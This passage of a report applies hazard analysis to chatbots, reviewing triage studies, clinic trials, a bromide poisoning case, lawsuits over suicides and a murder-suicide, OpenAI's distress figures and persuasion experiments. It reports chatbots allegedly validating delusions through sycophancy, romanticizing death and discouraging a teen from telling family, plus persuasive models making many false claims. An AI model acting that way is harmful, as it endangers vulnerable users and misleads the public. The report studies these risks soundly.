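In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of that format in two studies. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

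The first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style format and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages. The most striking result came from one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times per format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words. Two Claude models got the case right in both formats.

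This evidence suggested that the forced choice caused the failure, and an early version of the paper concluded that format rather than capability causes failures in triage. The second study then tested six models on the 60 original cases in four formats, and the effect reversed.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
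| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did better when they had to answer by choosing a letter, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that models triage better in natural conversation. They now argue only that the format strongly affects the score.

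The scale accounts for part of the 50%. Faced with possible ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. That plan is sensible, but the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so two language models used as judges often scored it as C, which counts as under-triage. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers similarly depended on something the patient had yet to find out, and a single-message test ends before the patient can report back.

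The format does not explain everything. With the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency room in all 12 of their answers about the asthma case that included test results, while ChatGPT Health had failed 13 of its 16 versions of that case. According to the testers' log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may explain the difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the six models were tested on only one of the 16 versions.

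Most of the models were marked wrong in every format when asthma was described by symptoms alone. The answer key may be at fault, since the physician who audited the scoring doubted that the emergency room was the only defensible answer. The reply undermines 52% as a general rate of missed emergencies, but a serious failure on one dangerous illness remains.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric triage usually relies on what a person reports, because there is rarely a blood test that shows how urgent the case is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 written cases in March and April 2026. These ranged from routine problems to emergencies and included depression, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a psychiatrist checked them all.

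The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same few cases recur across the models. When the researchers counted only cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians had rated as emergencies, the models under-triaged 8.1%. In the under-triaged cases, the models often identified severe deterioration but rated the need as less urgent because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. The models reported high confidence in all 23 under-triaged answers, so a control that sent only uncertain answers to a human would have caught none of them.

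Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. The models were right in only 20% of cases that needed attention within a week, although clinicians also disagreed more about cases in the middle of the scale. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more. This suggests that a seller can reduce missed emergencies by lowering the threshold for recommending urgent care, but with more false alarms as a result.

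The response format mattered little here. The models recognized 94% of emergencies with the four categories and 96% when Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead. But both results depend on unusually detailed messages. The typical message ran to 564 words and contained every fact needed for triage. Someone in a psychiatric crisis may write only two lines, or may ask for help with a grand plan that is a symptom of mania.

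### Conversations with members of the public

An experiment with real people shows how much incomplete messages can matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

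The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

The models, working alone from the full scenario, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, which had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition and was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

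The conversations lost information partly because people didn't tell the models enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario.

Second, people often failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, leaving out about half of the correct suggestions. They were hardly better than the models at telling correct conditions from incorrect ones.

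The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, predicted these results. Users sometimes scored below 20% with models that scored above 80% on matching exam questions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their scores did little to predict which scenarios real people would find hard. These findings are a reason for caution about every written-case test above, especially those that use polished messages from a language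 model.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and current models are several generations ahead of those tested. But even then, the models could usually identify the condition when they had the facts, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. A model that asks for missing symptoms and gives one clear recommendation would help most. Newer models may do this better, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher scores will lead to better results for users. The participants were also paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it either more carefully or less carefully.

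People in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was. Using the models did not measurably worsen these judgments compared with the control group, but it didn't correct them either.

### Models that assist clinicians

A clinician can supply missing facts and reject bad advice, so the same model may be safer in a clinic. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested this twice with a tool called AI Consult. The tool runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows green if all seems well, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a safety problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

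The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. It reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians who reviewed the records. The diagnostic reduction amounts to one fewer visit with an error for every 18 visits. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of their visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

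These results came from employees of Penda and OpenAI, which supplies the model. A more serious limitation is that reviewers saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will make care look better on paper even if the patient gets the same treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

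The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial run in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training, to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

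Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error extends from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not establish a benefit for patients. It did confirm the improvement in the records, where appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans were more common with the tool.

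The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, experts judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 918 mostly or definitely safe. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. Failing to use good advice was probably a bigger problem than following bad advice.

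The advice can matter a great deal when users take it in. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the tool with catching it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among American doctors with a much stronger model. They gave 101 physicians six of the NOHARM cases each, in random order, with different levels of access to AI. Physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. On average, they sent the model fewer than two messages per case, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the model's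 advice. This study also used written cases, so it did not measure patient outcomes.

### How severe the errors would be

These errors would fall into the following categories of the 2022 scheme, based on the worst plausible outcome of someone acting on each one.

| Error | What could follow | Severity category |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an infusion after a severe reaction | A second, fatal reaction | 1, catastrophic |
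| Waiting a day or two with worsening asthma or ketoacidosis | Respiratory failure, coma or death | 1, catastrophic |
| Lying down in a dark room with bleeding around the brain | Death or lasting brain damage | 1 or 2 |
| Delaying care in a psychiatric emergency | Suicide, or serious injury to the patient or someone else | 1 or 2 |
| Leaving out a test that all three NOHARM physicians called critical | A serious illness goes untreated | 1 or 2 |
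| Going to the emergency room with a minor complaint | Lost time, expense and worry | 4, minor |

The last row is harder to classify because Khlaaf and colleagues put consequential errors that affect many people in category 2. If a popular chatbot sent thousands of healthy people to the emergency room, its errors could reach that category just because of the number of people affected. An analyst who counted only missed emergencies would also overlook the people who wait longer because the emergency room is full.

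The severity ratings are fairly reliable because they depend on the effects of untreated illness. The error rates are harder to convert into probability levels, because not every error leads to an injury and most users are not having an emergency.

The Penda trial comes closest to measuring the probability of injury. Reviewers attributed no hospitalization or death to the tool among the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group. When no event occurs among *n* patients, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the rate here is probably below about 1 in 1,600 visits, which is level D or lower on the military bands. That estimate applies to a tool that advises a trained clinician who has examined the patient. None of these experiments provides a similar figure for people who consult a chatbot on their own.

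## Case reports and usage data on harm to health

Most people who consult a chatbot about their health do so outside any experiment, so evidence about their injuries comes from doctors' case reports, families' lawsuits, and the company that stores the conversations. These sources describe injuries from acting on one wrong answer, as the pharmacy customer did, and harm that builds up over weeks of conversation in which no single reply looks decisive.

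### One wrong answer: the bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a medical journal in August 2025, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements.

A blood test falsely showed far too much chloride because a large amount of bromide, a related chemical, raises the result of the usual test. Within a day of admission, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape. Doctors held him involuntarily, treated his psychosis and gave him intravenous fluids. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

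As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the dietary advice was about sodium. He decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in the hospital, and two weeks after leaving he was still stable without medication.

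His doctors never saw the conversation, but they suspect that ChatGPT's suggestion to swap chloride for bromide concerned another use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

The blood level and the recovery leave little doubt that bromide made the man ill. ChatGPT's role is less certain. Giving up chloride was his own idea, and he might have learned of bromide from a website. The model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both much less capable than current models. The case shows that this kind of accident can happen, but not how often.

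Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case by a reporter, pointed to the company's terms, which say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Such terms are only a warning, and asking the man whether he planned to eat the bromide would probably have been more effective. His injury would rank only as category 3 or 4 in the 2022 scheme because he recovered fully.

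Three recent lawsuits allege more serious injuries from ChatGPT's medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off their daughter's anti-seizure drug before she died. A pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* says that bad advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, which would be a case of under-triage. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit by David Rosenthal, who says ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses before he was hospitalized.

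### Harm that builds up over long conversations

According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a paper on the safety of chatbots for mental health, many clinicians have seen a minority of users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first.

One proposed mechanism is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. For example, someone might mention a suspicion about a relative, and the chatbot calls it understandable. The next day the person returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot builds on that. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of research on patients' use of language models, describes a proposal that agreement, personalization and imitation of the user's language combine in an "amplification spiral". Each reply might look harmless on its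 own, so single-message tests, such as the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues, can't detect the pattern.

The review also cautions that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and that the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) reported a patient whose psychosis was new, but noted that it is unclear how many such reports describe new illness rather than an existing illness getting worse. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

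### Three lawsuits over long conversations

The most detailed accounts come from lawsuits against OpenAI. They can include long extracts from conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case lacked. But complaints present only the plaintiffs' side, and their lawyers choose the extracts.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. According to Fortune (2025), the suit also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

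Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing OpenAI made in response in November 2025, which calls the death a tragedy "not caused by ChatGPT". The company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides' accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and cause harm in another.

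In August 2025, a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, alleging that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose" (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Soelberg's own estate is among the plaintiffs in a federal suit, which alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the federal case's overlap with the state case did not justify dismissing or pausing it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

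Adams may never have used ChatGPT herself. If the allegations are true, people around the user are also at risk, and a safeguard that detects only the user's suicidal thoughts would not protect them.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit against OpenAI alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it romanticized death. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, it allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

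Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit in October 2026. In this group of cases, OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT is a service and so isn't subject to the stricter rules of product liability. The families say ChatGPT's design is defective because it puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

The Raine, First County Bank and Habib suits now belong to one group. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the move, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits, and it was still in dispute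 whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

A hazard analyst does not have to wait for a court to decide whether the chatbot was the legal cause, because loss L1 requires only that it contributed to the risk. The worst plausible outcome is death, which is category 1, but the probability is much harder to determine.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentage of users who show signs of a mental health crisis but doesn't give the number of users. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, which gives the following totals.

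| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The first share covers only psychosis and mania, although Gomez and colleagues cited it as including suicidal thoughts too. The figures are weekly, so the number over a year is higher if different people show the signs each week.

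OpenAI warns that its detection system flags some conversations by mistake. When the signs are rare, these mistakes can greatly inflate the reported share of users. Suppose that 500 of every million users are planning suicide, and the system detects 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people. The reported share would then be 0.145%, almost three times the true 0.05%. OpenAI doesn't publish the error rates needed to correct for this. Its figure could also be too low, because some people hide their plans or describe them indirectly.

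In the same post, OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not say how common those replies were before the update, so the number remaining is unknown. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% before. OpenAI puts the model's reliability in long conversations at over 95%.

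The remaining 5% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people in the table ChatGPT fails each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Experts also disagreed about what a good reply looks like, with agreement between 71% and 77%. Mathias Habib died almost six months after this announcement. If his family's account is accurate, the safeguards still failed at least once, but one case can't show whether they fail more or less often than before.

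OpenAI said that later measurements might not be comparable, because its methods would change. In October 2026, a German study of patients seeking psychotherapy still cited company data showing more than a million users in severe distress.

### Why these figures don't give a rate of harm

The quantity that a hazard analyst wants is the extra risk that comes from using the chatbot:

extra risk = share of users who come to harm − share of the same users who would have come to harm without it

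Lawsuits and case reports describe some of the people who came to harm, but nobody knows what fraction of the total they represent. Dividing the 33 coordinated suits by 800 million weekly users gives a meaningless rate of about one in 24 million, which would be level E, "improbable", on the military bands. Most users never discuss anything dangerous with ChatGPT, and most people who are harmed never sue. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, connect them with the death and hire a lawyer. The Habibs waited three months for information from the Lebanese investigators before they found American lawyers.

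The number of suits also depends on publicity and on law firms, so the growth from 12 to 33 in ten months does not mean that harm nearly tripled. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on the same day in October. The states share lawyers, and the complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

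OpenAI's figures include a denominator but don't show what happened to users afterward. A conversation that shows signs of suicidal planning might be followed by a call to a crisis line, an attempt, or nothing that anyone else would notice. The company sees the messages, but a user who stops writing may have recovered, died or switched to another chatbot.

ChatGPT's effect on suicide risk is hard to estimate. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average, 80,000 of its 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have had recent conversations with it, some of them painful to read. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 800 more or fewer deaths a year, and the lawsuits are compatible with either.

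### Evidence that chatbots help some people

Chatbots may slightly reduce risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites surveys in which 24% to 49% of users turned to language models for mental health. It also notes that the first systematic reviews show potential for using such chatbots in treatment. However, a good result for a program that clinicians designed for therapy and tested on selected patients is weak evidence about a general chatbot that someone uses alone.

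Benefits are also less likely to be reported than injuries. If a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend, that person has no reason to sue, and a doctor is unlikely to write up the case. But individual accounts of benefit, like those of harm, are weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause, because a person who felt better after a conversation might have felt better anyway.

### Searching health records

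The closest attempt to count cases in a known population is a Danish study described in Aarhus University's *New research*. Researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. The records ran from September 2022 to June 2025. Two researchers read every matching note and judged whether it described possible harm.

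The search found notes on 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm, most often because a chatbot seemed to have reinforced a delusion. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as trying to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000 in the Danish study. OpenAI's share for psychosis and mania is also 0.07%, but the two figures are not comparable, because the Danish figure counts possible harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years and OpenAI's counts signs of illness among all users in a week. The Danish figure is probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and recorded only what came up. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg".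 The 38 are also 30% of the 126 patients with a relevant note, which is probably too high as a share of users, because a doctor is more likely to write down a chatbot conversation that caused trouble.

As the researchers emphasize, the study doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared without chatbots. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He still considers the evidence strong enough to advise people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, to be cautious. This is reasonable, because advising caution has little downside and requires less proof than estimating how often the harm occurs.

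### What would yield a rate

The simplest improvement is to ask every patient about chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), the German study, examined this use among people seeking psychotherapy at a university clinic and noted that estimates for patients are largely lacking. A count of patients who use chatbots would supply the missing denominator for a study like the Danish one. But a survey at a single point in time can't show whether the chatbot use or the worsening symptoms came first. People may use a chatbot more because they are getting worse, and a simple comparison would then make the chatbot look harmful even if it had no effect.

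To separate the two, researchers would have to follow people over time. With users' consent, they could link chat histories to medical records and compare people who had similar symptoms at the start but used chatbots different amounts. They could also compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of light use. Neither design fully solves the problem, because a crisis can both increase use and cause the injury.

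A company could run a randomized trial to measure how a new safeguard affects users' health. It would give the safeguard first to a random half of the users who agreed to take part, then compare the two groups' medical records. The company needs to know this effect when it chooses a hazard control. The trial would not measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, and it would be unethical if the safeguard were already known to prevent deaths.

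Even then, the trial would have to be very large because deaths are rare. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of one million users would have about 100 a year. If the safeguard prevented a fifth of them, the protected group would have 80 deaths and the other group 100. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in six. A trial that counted emergency visits for self-harm could be much smaller, because those visits are more common than deaths.

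## Experiments on messages tailored to the individual

Persuasion is easier to test than harm to health, because researchers can't ethically give a random half of a group dangerous medical advice. To test persuasion, they can ask a random half of a group to read an argument for sanctions against China, then compare the two halves' opinions. The largest series of such experiments had nearly 77,000 participants, so its estimates are far more precise than any available for harm to health.

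### Persuasion, tailoring and reach

Suppose a lender uses a language model to advertise expensive loans to newly unemployed people. Of every 1,000, 10 would take the loan without seeing an advertisement. A standard advertisement would persuade another 20, and tailoring it to each person would persuade 2 more. The model also makes it cheap to reach a million people, which multiplies the number of borrowers without changing these rates.

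These three effects are easy to confuse. A report could accurately say that personalized AI advertising won over 22 people in 1,000, even though 20 of them would have taken the loan after the standard advertisement. The distinction also matters when choosing a hazard control, because if the seller of the model forbade customers to put personal data into their prompts, the ban would protect only the other 2.

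Researchers isolate the effect of tailoring by randomly assigning people to different messages on the same subject. One group reads messages matched to their own characteristics, such as age and party, a second reads a generic message, and a control group reads nothing persuasive. Some experiments add another group that reads messages tailored to someone else, so a retired conservative might read an appeal to young liberals.

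tailoring gain = effect of the matched message − effect of the generic message

The mismatched message helps to show whether the fit itself matters, because a message aimed at any group might be livelier than a generic one and so work better on everyone. The experiment still needs a generic message, because if the matched message does better than the mismatched one, tailoring may have helped or the bad fit may have put people off.

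### A test with all three messages

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used all three. Participants in the United States reported their demographic and political characteristics, and a web application inserted up to nine of these into a prompt for GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each message raised support for a policy position compared with the control group.

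| Issue | Generic | Matched to the reader | Matched to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the matched message did 1.37 points worse than the generic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the NATO result, the generic message did better than both the matched and mismatched ones. Without the generic message for comparison, the matched message's lead of almost five points over the mismatched one would have looked like strong evidence for tailoring.

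More data didn't help either. Each additional characteristic in the prompt added an average of 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone, in which case better models would not make tailoring much more effective. Another possibility is that GPT-4 captured the beliefs of particular groups only crudely and wrote for stereotypes of them, a problem that might shrink as models improve. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that testing one model with one style of prompt can't show that tailoring never works.

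Other experiments have had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) tested messages matched to people's psychological profiles in marketing, politics and health. The matched message did better in 30 of 33 tests, significantly so in 20. However, some of those tests measured how persuasive people found a message, which does not show whether it changed their minds.

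### What the 81.2% is measured against

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 900 people and 600 live debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after each debate.

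The main result is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% compared with a debate between two humans without personal data. The other results use the same baseline.

| Opponent | Had personal data? | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
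| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% increase therefore combines the effects of two changes, replacing the human opponent with a machine and giving that machine personal data. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, a rise of about 49% in the odds.

The original article called that smaller difference statistically significant. An *Author Correction* (September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected rise is 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The finding that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans still holds.

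Odds can also make an effect sound larger than it is. If 30% of people would otherwise reach a given level of agreement, their odds are 30 to 70. Raising those odds by 81.2% brings the share to about 44%. That is a big increase, but the number of people who agree rises by far less than 81%. The article's other headline figure, that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs where one side did better, is the same result in another form (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

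Later papers often omit or misstate the baseline for the 81.2% figure. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) quotes it without a baseline, so a reader could take it for the benefit of adding personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes it as an increase in the probability of persuasion from personalization. Dalmiere and colleagues used the figure to calculate how many participants their own experiment needed, but detecting an effect the size of the corrected 48.7% would take more than twice as many. In their experiment, personalized texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did.

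With the right baseline, the two studies mostly stop conflicting. Hackenburg and Margetts estimate a slightly negative effect and Salvi and colleagues a positive one, but neither estimate differs significantly from zero. There may still be a real difference, because a model can use personal data more flexibly in a debate than in a single message, but neither experiment was large enough to settle this. There were few other experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly personalized its messages.

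### How tailoring compares with other methods

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from tailoring precisely in a much larger set of experiments. Its three studies involved 76,977 adults in Britain and 19 models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes.

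Conversations without personal data moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personal data added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5%. The data included more than demographics. In one method, the prompt contained the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and in others, the researchers trained models on such data. No method added more than a point in any of the studies.

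Several other changes had larger effects, including post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to present facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
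| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The fourth method generates at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sends the one that the second model predicts will work best. On leading commercial models, it added only 0.63 points, hardly more than personal data did. But it made a small version of Llama, a model that anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This limits what an API seller can prevent, because a blocked customer could run such a model on a laptop.

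These models are now old. A newer one might use personal data better, but the other methods may improve too, and the experiment gives little reason to expect tailoring to overtake them.

### Persuasion and false claims

The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims, many of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings to a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when the prompt asked for information, compared with 78% for other prompts.

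The researchers also estimated that a conversation using every effective method at once would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them (almost seven) inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them (about one) inaccurate, in an average conversation.

The errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell slightly but it didn't become more persuasive. If the errors are a side effect, a company could improve its model's accuracy without making it much less persuasive. Honest campaigns would welcome that, but it would do little to limit dishonest campaigns.

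A hazard analyst can classify the false claims more easily than the persuasion, because false claims can lead to consequential errors (L4). But the experiments counted what the models wrote and didn't record what happened to anyone who believed it.

### Conversations about candidates

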